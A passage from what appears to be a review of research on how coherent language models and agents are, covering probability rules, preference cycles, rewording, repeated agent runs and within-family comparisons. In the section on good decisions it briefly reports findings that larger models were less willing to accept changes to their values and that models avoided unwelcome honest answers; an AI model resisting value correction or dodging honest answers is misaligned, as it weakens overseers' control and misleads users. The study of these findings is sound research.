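| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27* | 0.30 | 0.53 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28* | 0.50 | 0.49 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35* | 0.64 | 0.40 | 1,100 |

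GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku, but the data don't show which of the two is more coherent. Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, but averaging over several wordings of a question would remove much of GLM's incoherence and leave Gemini's. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most items and consistently wrong on a few, sometimes even when the prompt supplied every number it needed.

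### What seven models say about capability

Potash didn't compare the residuals with a capability index. With seven models, a Spearman correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level.

This study's best evidence for a link between capability and coherence is the gap between Anthropic's two models. Haiku, a small and fast model, had three times the mean residual of Opus on the same items, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Potash ran Haiku first as a cheap test of the software and presents it as a reference point, but Haiku's figures in the table come from the same prompts as the other models' figures.

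The more coherent models in the study also tended to give more accurate direct answers. Across the seven models, the Spearman correlation between mean residual and error was 0.79, or 0.89 if the nearly tied Gemini and GLM swap places. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a model's error limits how incoherent it can be. Accuracy on these items is also a much narrower measure than an index of general capability. Gemini had the largest error of the seven, well above Haiku's, even though its residual was smaller than Haiku's.

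Within each model, larger residuals went with larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Direct answers with a residual above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of those with a residual below 0.1. A user could therefore use residuals to flag unreliable answers without knowing the truth, although the residual doesn't show whether to trust the direct answer or the implied value. When residuals were large, the implied value was closer to the truth on 64% of items for Gemini but 28% for Haiku.

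Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, but they differ from the others in many ways, so it is better to compare wordings of the same question within each model. Some wordings led to longer reasoning, but the correlation between reasoning length and the residual was between -0.08 and 0.13, and every interval included zero. These correlations reflect natural variation in length at one setting per model, so they don't show what would happen if a user turned reasoning off or up.

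The models ran at different effort settings. Grok ran at low effort because of cost, GLM and DeepSeek ran at high effort because they have no medium setting, and the other four ran at medium. The estimates of persistent incoherence are also imprecise because they come from only 57 items. The interval for Opus runs from 0 to 0.14, so its estimate of zero doesn't show that it is more coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol on this measure.

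### Why simple tests pass while harder ones fail

Most of the differences between Potash's models would have disappeared on an easier test. Each model's probabilities for the possible states of a latent variable nearly always summed to about one. Residuals were also tiny when an item supplied every number and needed only a short calculation. The table gives mean residuals for four of the models on two kinds of item, fault diagnosis and multi-part claims. In fault diagnosis, a machine has one of three possible faults. A multi-part claim is true only if every part is true, and the model has to judge each part from reports of varying reliability.

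| Item | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault diagnosis, numbers given | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Fault diagnosis, described in words | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.110 |
| Multi-part claim, numbers given | 0.012 | 0.046 | 0.169 | 0.376 |
| Multi-part claim, described in words | 0.164 | 0.230 | 0.641 | 0.798 |

If a model calculates every probability correctly, its answers will agree with each other. When a prompt says "usually" instead of giving a number, the model has to choose a number, and it may choose a different one in each request. But Haiku's residual was only 0.110 on fault diagnosis with words in place of numbers, so words alone aren't the main difficulty. Claims with several parts require more intermediate judgments, and errors in those judgments don't necessarily cancel.

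A model can also pass an easy test without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always answers 50% satisfies the negation rule, the rewording rule and the law of total probability. It fails the conditional rule, which requires it to give the conjunction a probability of $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ instead of 0.5. This may be why the conditional rule tracked accuracy so much better than the others.

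Probabilities can also be coherent for two exclusive possibilities but not for three. According to support theory, a psychological account of human judgment, people's probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to about one, but their probabilities for three or more exclusive possibilities sum to more than one. Li and colleagues found a similar difference in Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from one by 0.064 on average, while its probabilities for three exclusive labels summed to 1.14. A pull towards 0.5 would have this effect. With $c=0.1$, three labels with a true probability of 1/3 would each receive about 0.37, for a total of 1.10, while the probabilities for a statement and its negation would still sum to one. This pull can't fully explain Jev's results, because its probabilities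 for a statement and its negation summed to about 1.05.

Jev's average miss on negation was still smaller than that of the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, with either written or next-word probabilities. With next-word probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Qwen's written probabilities missed by more than 0.1 in 12% of pairs, against 19% for Jev, but Qwen's misses were larger. TypeSafe trained Jev to return calibrated probabilities, so its advantage may come from that training and doesn't suggest greater general capability. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly. If other leading models do equally well, the rule can no longer distinguish between them.

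### Extreme confidence and apparent coherence

CoherenceBench is a set of tests presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) describes the tests in detail under the name C1. Its main experiment compared three measures of confidence in one Qwen model with 30 billion parameters: the probability the model stated, the probability it gave to "True" when judging its own answer, and the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed.

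One test uses two-step questions, such as where the author of a certain novel was born, which require identifying the author and then the birthplace. Once the model knows the author, finding the birthplace can't be harder than answering the whole question, so the model's confidence in the second step shouldn't be lower. It was lower on 31% of questions when confidence was measured by agreement between samples, but on only 4.9% when measured by stated probability.

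The stated probabilities passed more often because most were close to 1. If a model is certain of everything, its confidence in the whole question equals its confidence in each step, and this satisfies the multiplication rule too, because $1=1\times1$. Stated probabilities close to 1 fail badly on a test that adds up confidence over different answers to one question, where the total should be 1. The totals were off by 5.1 on average, as would happen if the model gave about six different answers and was almost certain of each. Confidence measured by agreement between samples always passes this test, because the shares of samples giving each answer add up to 1.

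The 31% figure probably overstates the incoherence, because a share calculated from 16 samples is noisy. If the model's true agreement rate were 80% on both questions, chance alone would put the second share below the first about 41% of the time. Matta and colleagues argue that sampling noise doesn't explain the violations they found, since inconsistency increased with more samples, but they show this for reworded questions, not for this test. They also acknowledge that the share of agreeing samples may not represent what the model believes.

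Matta and colleagues' main experiment found large RMS calibration errors for these methods: 0.78 for stated probabilities, 0.70 for the probability of "True" and 0.25 for agreement. *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, the conference abstract, describes the methods as violating the rules "despite appearing well-calibrated", but these errors don't support the claim about calibration. The experiment does show that extreme confidence can make a poorly calibrated model look coherent.

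According to the abstract, training a model with a penalty for guaranteed betting losses also improved coherence more than training it on Brier scores, including on material unlike the training data. If so, developers can improve coherence directly, and two equally capable models could differ in coherence because only one had this training.

Matta and colleagues repeated their tests on nine more models, with 200 questions per task, and found no clear relation between size and most measures of coherence. They contradict themselves on sensitivity to wording, describing smaller models as more sensitive in one passage but reporting in another that sensitivity increases with size within the LLaMA-3 family.

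### Probabilities estimated from internal states

Researchers with access to a model's weights can estimate its probabilities without asking the model for them. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, false or neither. They applied the classifiers to 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

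They also used the classifiers on conditional statements of the form "Given $x$, $P$". In the three-valued logic they chose, such a statement is true only if $P$ is true and $x$ isn't false, so it can't be more probable than $P$ alone. A pair of statements is coherent if it satisfies four rules of this kind. For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs satisfied all four.

Exact coherence is a strict standard because a violation of any size counts as a failure. The probabilities usually needed only small changes to become coherent, typically 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for word meanings. Some of this incoherence may come from the classifiers rather than the models.

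Dies and colleagues mainly studied the stability of a belief, which they define as the share of other statements not rejected by the model that, when assumed true, keep the belief's probability above a threshold. Average stability was typically 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. When they challenged the models in conversation, less stable beliefs tended to shift more than more stable ones of equal probability. This held for 10 of the 12 models in each subject, though only 11 of the 36 individual estimates had intervals entirely above zero.

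Several of the smallest models had less stable beliefs about medicines than larger models from the same developers, but neither parameter count nor depth was consistently related to stability across subjects. However, parameter count is only a rough guide to capability. All 12 models were also released between February 2024 and March 2025, so they cover little of the range on which Potash's leading models stood out.

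## Consistency of choices and of repeated answers

A model can contradict itself without stating any probabilities. Its choices may form a cycle, where it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, or it may answer a question correctly and then get a reworded version wrong. On most tests with ordinary questions, more capable models do both less often. The trend is much weaker for agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Some of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, or from losing crude habits such as always picking the first option.

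### Choices between imagined outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 imagined outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the question, which gave a probability that the model would choose outcome $x$ over outcome $y$. They then looked for utilities, numbers expressing how much the model values each outcome, that would explain those probabilities. They assumed that each utility varies from one choice to the next around an average $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The chance of choosing $x$ is then $\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ stands for the cumulative normal distribution and

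$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

If one outcome has a much higher utility than another, the model should choose it nearly every time. If the utilities are equal, it should choose each one half the time.

They drew random sets of three outcomes and calculated the probability that a model's choices among them formed a cycle. This probability fell sharply as scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU rose. It was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for a model that chooses at random. The fitted utilities also predicted stronger models' choices better than weaker models' choices.

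Another test compared the utility a model assigns to an uncertain event with the utilities it assigns to the possible outcomes. For example, a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028 could mean a win for any of several candidates. If the model's choices are coherent, the utility of that event should equal the average utility of the individual wins, weighted by their probabilities. The gap between the two values tended to be smaller in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of -0.676.

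These results are good evidence that strong models choose less randomly, but they don't show that weak models have conflicting preferences. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes consistently but picks the better of any two only 90% of the time. Random errors alone would then produce a cycle in 9% of triples, compared with about 1% if it picked the better one 99% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that stronger models were also more decisive, which would lower their cycle rate even if every model's underlying ranking were equally consistent.

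### Choices that commit a model to the work

Choices between imagined outcomes have no consequences for the model, so in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to start on whatever they chose. In one experiment, each model chose from 900 pairs drawn from 200 questions: 180 from Quora and 20 written to elicit the kind of essay that models produce when they can write about anything. In another, each model chose from 720 pairs drawn from 180 work tasks in GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark covering many occupations. The researchers then calculated the share of available triples that formed a cycle.

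On the questions, models with higher scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index produced cycles less often, with a Spearman correlation of -0.65 ($p<0.01$). The scores ranged widely, from 12 for Llama 3.1 8B to 57 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

However, some models strongly favoured either the first or the second option, and this bias alone can produce cycles. If the order is random, a model that always picks the first option produces as many cycles as coin tosses would. Wang and colleagues measured the bias in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. A bias of 200 points means that a model choosing between two equally attractive options picks the favoured position about 76% of the time. Without the models that had a bias of 200 points or more, the correlation for questions weakened to -0.43 ($p=0.13$, 14 models), and the correlation for work tasks was only -0.22 ($p=0.48$, 13 models).

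Capability may still matter despite the weaker correlations, because with 14 models, an observed correlation of -0.43 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.8 to 0.2. Of the six models excluded from the question experiment, four were among the six least capable, and none reasoned before answering. Models that reasoned first had much smaller position biases, averaging 94 points against 230 for the others on questions, and 101 against 417 on work tasks. The trend in the full sample could therefore partly reflect which models reason before they choose.

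Wang and colleagues reply that the full sample is more representative, because choices that form a cycle are incoherent whatever the cause. This is a fair answer if the concern is that someone could exploit the model's choices. It is less convincing as a defence of their broader claim that more capable models have more coherent preferences about tasks, since a habit of picking the first option isn't a preference about tasks. The same habit could have affected the earlier study by Mazeika and colleagues. They presented the options in both orders, which makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent between all outcomes. Choices sampled from complete indifference also form cycles 25% of the time.

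A measure of preference strength that does correct for position provides better support. Wang and colleagues gave every question a score, and the difference between two scores predicts the probability that the model will choose one question over the other, with a separate term for position. Strength is the average distance of these probabilities from 0.5. It rose with capability for both questions (0.52) and work tasks (0.60). Random or circular choices tend to give every option a similar score, so high strength also suggests that a ranking fits the choices fairly well.

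### Whether the choice of index matters

A correlation with one index could merely reflect how its publisher built it, so Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis with six other measures, including ECI, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes between anonymous answers. The table gives Spearman correlations with the cycle rate, so a negative value means cycles were rarer in models with higher scores.

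| Measure | Models | Cycles on Quora questions | Cycles on GDPval tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 15 | -0.82 | -0.70 |
| ECI | 16 | -0.76 | -0.69 |
| LMArena, adjusted for writing style | 20 | -0.69 | -0.56 |
| LMArena | 20 | -0.63 | -0.44 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Index | 20 | -0.59 | -0.62 |
| Release date | 20 | -0.57 | -0.45 |

The result has the same sign for every capability measure, and the measures largely agree about which models are more capable. Their correlations with the Intelligence Index ranged from 0.75 for LMArena to 0.97 for GPQA Diamond and the Coding Index. The choice of index makes little difference for a sample with such a wide range of capability.

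The -0.76 correlation for ECI comes from a different sample than the Intelligence Index correlation, because Epoch AI had no score for four of the 20 models, two of which had strong position biases on the questions. The table therefore doesn't show that ECI predicts cycles better than the Intelligence Index does. None of the correlations in the table excludes models with strong position biases, so this check doesn't answer the objection about position bias. Release date also correlates with the cycle rate, so it is hard to separate capability from other changes in how developers have trained models since 2024.

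### Orderly preferences and good decisions

Having few cycles is a weak standard of rationality because it requires only that the choices fit a ranking. Expected utility theory also requires that choices under uncertainty fit the chooser's probabilities. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.3, and its other choices imply that getting wet is five times as bad as carrying an umbrella. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected disutility of $0.3\times5=1.5$, against 1 for taking it. If the model recommends leaving it, that conflicts with its probability for rain and its other choices, even though none of its choices form a cycle.

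In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested models against this stricter standard. They asked for a model's beliefs, estimated its utilities from its decisions, and then divided the losses from bad decisions between false beliefs and wrong preferences. They concluded that models fall short of maximising expected utility. Wang and colleagues describe the finding as only moderate internal coherence. This is compatible with a cycle rate below 1%, since a model could rank outcomes that are certain almost perfectly and still handle probabilities badly.

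Even a model that met the stricter standard could have bad preferences, since greater coherence makes a preference more predictable but not more desirable. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o's choices implied trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also found that larger models were less willing to accept future changes to their values. All 20 models tested by Wang and colleagues avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

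### Rewording the question

The distinction between consistency and quality also applies to factual answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions from four benchmarks. GPT-4.1 mini reworded the questions and checked that the new versions asked for the same information. A second program checked that the original and new versions implied each other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and judged that 92% to 98% asked the same thing. The models ran with random sampling switched off, so changes in their answers should come mainly from the wording.

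The table gives results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The fifth column shows how often the grade for the original question (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from the most common grade across all the wordings. The last column shows the same measure for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. All figures are percentages, and the Qwen 3 models had extended reasoning switched off.

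| Model | Correct on original wording | Correct on at least one wording | Correct on every wording | Grade changed, TruthfulQA | Grade changed, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 85.7 | 58.5 | 9.1 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70.6 | 82.0 | 48.9 | 11.1 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 65.2 | 75.5 | 44.1 | 13.7 | 15.0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 62.6 | 74.3 | 41.2 | 11.7 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 72.2 | 40.2 | 16.4 | 19.1 |
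| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.3 | 69.0 | 29.8 | 16.5 | 21.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 47.4 | 68.3 | 31.9 | 15.7 | 16.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.8 | 60.5 | 25.7 | 17.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 35.7 | 63.0 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9 | 47.8 | 15.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.8 | 51.0 | 13.1 | 17.2 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 20.4 | 43.1 | 8.5 | 21.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 16.9 | 37.4 | 7.0 | 23.1 | 21.8 |

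On TruthfulQA, rewording a question changed the grade much less often for the more accurate models. The Spearman correlation between accuracy on the original wording and the rate of changed grades is -0.94. Even the most accurate model, GPT-4.1, answered only 58.5% of questions correctly in every wording, compared with its ordinary score of 76.3%.

On SimpleQA the relationship disappears, with a correlation of 0.24 between accuracy and changed grades. Two of the weakest models there, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, were the most consistent because they almost always declined to answer (97% and 95% of the time, respectively, on a sample of the questions). GPT-4.1 attempted most of the questions and got 38% right, so it had many more chances to change its answer.

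Faghih and colleagues interpret success on at least one wording as knowledge that a model has but can't reliably retrieve. Some of this success must be luck, because a model that guesses with a 20% chance of being right on each of five wordings has a 67% chance of getting at least one right, if the guesses are independent. The number of wordings also affects the stricter measure, success on every wording. A model with a 90% chance of being right on each of five wordings has only a 59% chance of getting all five right, again assuming independence.

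Faghih and colleagues also had each model reword SimpleQA questions before answering them. This raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, correct answers rose only from 9.2% to 12.3%, while wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so rewording mostly made that model guess more often.

The results for the two mathematics benchmarks are harder to use. In one of the study's tables, GPT-4.1 was right on every wording of 70.0% of the school-level GSM8K problems, but in another the figure is 87.2%. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study can't show how consistently the leading models of 2026 answer.

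### Agents that repeat a task

An agent has more chances to be inconsistent than a model that answers a single question, because an early decision affects every later step. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages. Each agent could search for titles, retrieve a text or submit an answer. It attempted every question ten times, and Mehta counted the different sequences of actions it used. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the number of sequences and correctness, adjusted for question difficulty.

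| Model | Accuracy | Sequences per ten runs | Accuracy with one or two sequences | Accuracy with four or more | Correlation after adjusting for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% | -0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% | -0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% | -0.49 |

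Four models are too few to establish a trend with capability, and these four rank differently on different measures. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the seven models in the audit of Humanity's Last Exam, but it had the lowest accuracy here and was less consistent than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Each model was more often correct on questions where it behaved consistently. Much of this association comes from question difficulty, because on an easy question an agent running any of the models goes straight to the right passage. After adjusting for difficulty, the correlation remained substantial for Gemini, was weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappeared for Claude. Mehta attributes Claude's result to a ceiling effect, since Claude was both consistent and correct on 68% of the questions.

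The pattern seemed to reverse on hard questions. The agents behaved consistently in 61 combinations of a model and a hard question, and the automatic marker scored 52 of them as wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". With a more forgiving marker, consistent behaviour no longer went with lower accuracy on hard questions. In about 36 of the 52 cases, though, the agent did take much the same route to a wrong answer each time. That number is weak evidence about consistency itself, because Mehta classed a question as hard if the four models' average accuracy on it was below 40%, so most answers to hard questions were wrong by definition.

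Repeated errors limit how much users can gain from running an agent several times. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed worked better. For Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, the accepted answers were 87% to 88% accurate, but 38% to 46% of questions went unanswered. For Gemini, the accepted answers were only 73% accurate, barely above its normal accuracy.

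The more consistent models were also more consistent when they were wrong. Claude took only one or two routes on 61% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 25% for Llama. Both models were less consistent on these questions than overall, where the figures were 78% for Claude and 31% for Llama. But the user of a very consistent agent gets fewer warnings, because fewer of its errors come with varied routes. Mehta's best measure of consistency scored 0.62 for Claude and 0.78 for Gemini at detecting wrong answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence was even less useful, scoring between 0.48 and 0.55 for the three models Mehta tested.

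### Reliability over two years of releases

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Agents built on these models made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. An agent's outcome consistency on a task is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of its attempts that succeeded. Its score for each benchmark is the average over that benchmark's tasks.

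An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1 for it, and four successes out of five score 0.36. With five runs, the measure somewhat overstates consistency, since an agent whose success depended on a coin toss would average 0.2 instead of 0. Rabanser and colleagues also measured how similar the agent's actions were between runs and how much its costs varied. They averaged these measures into a consistency score, then averaged that with scores for robustness and predictability to get overall reliability.

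Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The small overall gain is more surprising because the predictability score is one minus the Brier score, so higher accuracy alone should have raised it. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but outcome consistency remained low. On GAIA, discrimination didn't improve noticeably, and it worsened in some of the newest models.

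Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more between runs. This may be true of their actions, but a simpler explanation for their outcomes is that repeated failure also counts as consistency. A weak agent that always solves the same 10% of tasks and always fails the rest has a perfect outcome consistency of 1. A strong agent might always solve 50%, solve another 30% on three attempts out of five, and never solve the remaining 20%. Its accuracy is 68%, but its outcome consistency is only about 0.71.

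A benchmark's difficulty can therefore decide which model looks more consistent. Suppose a weak model succeeds on half its attempts at each easy task and never on hard ones, while a strong model always succeeds on easy tasks and on half its attempts at each hard one. On a benchmark of easy tasks, the strong model would look perfectly consistent and the weak one completely inconsistent. On a benchmark of hard tasks, the result would be reversed, because the weak model would fail every time. This may partly explain why more accurate models were more consistent on TruthfulQA but not on SimpleQA, where most models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly.

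GAIA sorts its tasks into three levels of difficulty, so Rabanser and colleagues could look for this effect. They expected models to be least consistent on medium tasks. Instead, consistency usually rose or fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest, depending on the model. That would happen if success was uncertain even on the easy tasks for some models, and only on the hard tasks for others. To separate the effect of capability from that of difficulty, researchers would have to compare models on tasks where their success rates are equal.

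The study is also limited to two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and includes only 26 customer-service tasks. Rabanser and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero where they could, while Mehta used 0.7, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Rabanser and colleagues also corrected an error in how an earlier version of their paper calculated outcome consistency, so citations of the older figures need checking.

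### A different meaning of incoherence

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) asks what kind of errors a model makes. It divides error into bias, the part that stays the same between attempts, and variance, the part that changes:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

The paper calls the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". It is zero for a model that picks the same wrong option every time and high for one whose errors are scattered among the options. The paper compares failures dominated by bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and those dominated by variance to industrial accidents.

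This measure behaves very differently from outcome consistency. Suppose a model scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The model's average score falls short of 1 by $1-p$, so the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$. The variance is $p(1-p)$ and the total error is $1-p$. The share of error due to variance is therefore $p$, the success rate.

| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency | Share of error due to variance |
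|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 80% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 99% |

A model with a 99% success rate is almost perfectly consistent by one measure and almost completely incoherent by the other. Both results can hold because error-incoherence describes only the few remaining failures. With this scoring, error-incoherence would rise with capability even if the stronger model were steadier on every task.

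The paper starts from the "hot mess" theory, which holds that behaviour tends to become less coherent, and harder to explain by a single goal, as intelligence increases. In a synthetic environment, variance came to dominate the error as models grew. This need not conflict with the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that a single set of utilities fits the choices of larger models better, because variance can make up a larger share of the error even when variance itself falls. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10. A small model answers 12 and 16 equally often, so its squared bias is 16, its variance is 4, and variance makes up 20% of its error. A large model answers 10 and 12 equally often, so its squared bias and variance are both 1, and variance makes up 50% of its error. The large model is more accurate and less variable, but its error-incoherence is 2.5 times as high.

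## Older and newer, smaller and larger models of one family

Most of the correlations so far pool models from several developers, which helps someone choosing among all the models on the market. Pooled correlations can't show whether reliability improves within one developer's line, which a customer needs to know when deciding whether to upgrade to a newer release or pay for a larger tier.

### How a pooled correlation can mislead

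Suppose family A has three models with index scores of 140, 150 and 160, and each breaks a rule of probability on 10% of questions. Family B has models at 110, 120 and 130, and each breaks the rule on 30%. Across the six models, the Spearman correlation between index score and violation rate is -0.88. A customer who upgraded within either family would see no improvement, even though the correlation looks like strong evidence that capability improves coherence.

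Pooling families can also make coherence appear to worsen with capability when it improves within each family. Suppose family A's violation rates are instead 30%, 25% and 20%, and family B's are 15%, 10% and 5%. Both families improve with every step up the index, but the pooled correlation between the index and violation rates is +0.54. Differences between developers can also hide part of a real trend. The harmful effect that Merrill and colleagues found in long-range game forecasts grew stronger once they adjusted for developer.

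The usual remedy is to subtract each family's average from the figures for its own models. For model $i$ in family $f$, with index score $x_{fi}$ and violation rate $y_{fi}$, the centred values are

$$\tilde x_{fi}=x_{fi}-\bar x_f,\qquad \tilde y_{fi}=y_{fi}-\bar y_f$$

In the second example, the centred index scores are -10, 0 and 10 in both families and the centred violation rates are 5, 0 and -5, so the correlation is -1. In the first example, all the centred violation rates are zero, so there is no trend to measure. To test whether chance could explain a centred correlation, researchers shuffle the models within each family and recompute it. Two families of three models allow only 36 arrangements, so even a perfect correlation is limited evidence.

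In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) applied this method to conventionality rather than calibration or coherence, but the analysis shows what centring can and can't do. He asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree" and scored how unusual each model's answers were compared with those of all the others. Among 58 models from six developers, newer models tended to give more conventional answers, with a family-centred correlation of -0.27 ($p=0.042$).

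However, release order is partly mixed up with tier. Google's series, for example, runs from Gemini 2.5 Pro to later releases of the smaller Flash models. When Parikh compared releases only within a tier, the correlation weakened to -0.12 ($p=0.42$). Even this average may not describe any single family, since the correlation was -0.70 for Qwen's flagship models and +0.40 for Claude's. Centring removes differences between developers, but a study still has to separate tiers from generations.

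### Three Claude models and two rules

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) directly tests coherence within one family. It gives several models two sets of questions. The first tests the conjunction rule. The second is a dose-response test, which presents versions of a scenario with steadily stronger evidence for or against an outcome, so the model's probability should move steadily in one direction. The table shows the share of comparisons each model got wrong in English, and the average over ten languages for the two models tested in all ten.

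| Model | Conjunction errors, English | Conjunction errors, ten languages | Dose-response reversals, English | Dose-response reversals, ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8.5% | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.5% | 33.3% | 34.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | not tested | 29.2% | not tested |

Opus 4.6 was no more coherent than Haiku 4.5 on this test. The two models reversed the expected order equally often, although Opus has an ECI of about 155 and Haiku about 143. Sonnet, a larger tier than Haiku, did slightly worse than Haiku in nine of the ten languages.

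The improvement on conjunctions in English is weak evidence of a real difference between Haiku and Sonnet, because Haiku's 5% error rate may reflect a single error. All the published rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 comparisons per language. The results in ten languages make a real difference more likely, although the questions are the same ones translated.

The reversal rate has a different weakness: its definition is unclear. Cho and Koshiyama describe a reversal only as a break in the expected order and don't mention ties. Suppose a model gives a student a 40%, 55%, 55% and 50% chance of passing after one, two, three and four hours of revision. One of the three steps goes down and another is level, so the reversal rate is 33% if ties don't count as reversals and 67% if they do. Models that answer in round numbers would produce many ties, and a larger model might produce fewer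 ties but more true reversals, or the opposite.

Random variation could also account for much of the rate. If a model's answers rose by 4 points per step on average, but each answer varied randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points, about 29% of neighbouring answers would be in the wrong order. A model answering entirely at random would reverse 50%. Opus ran at a higher sampling temperature than the other two (1.0 instead of 0.7), which may have made its answers noisier and hidden an advantage.

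A conjunction error breaks a rule of probability in any scenario, but a dose-response reversal is a contradiction only if the model ranks the evidence in the same order as the question writer. For example, four hours of revision may be a sign that a student is struggling rather than well prepared. Unless independent readers check the expected order, some reversals could be reasonable answers to badly ordered questions.

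A LessWrong post, *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, describes a test in which models estimate the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the number of members in a bird genus, family or order. A genus can't have more members than the family it belongs to, so each percentile for the genus should be no higher than the same percentile for the family. If a model gives a 90th percentile of 40 for a genus and 35 for its family, its estimates are inconsistent, whatever the true numbers are. The test covered Claude Sonnet 4.6 and its successor, Sonnet 5. The design is useful, but with only 54 questions per model the test was too small to rank the strongest models, and it doesn't show that the upgrade improved coherence.

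### Chances of success and failure

The main test in *OptimismBench* also covers these three Claude models. Each model reads descriptions of 60 everyday situations, such as a student preparing for an exam, and separately estimates the percentage chance of success and of failure. The two estimates should sum to 100. Cho and Koshiyama subtract 100 from each sum and report the average, which they interpret as optimism if positive and pessimism if negative.

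Haiku's average excess was +6.1 points, Opus's was -5.1 and Sonnet's was -7.7. The sizes of these average errors are again close together, and Sonnet, the middle tier, has the largest. But positive and negative errors cancel in a signed average, so a model whose sums were 120 half the time and 80 the other half would get a perfect score of zero.

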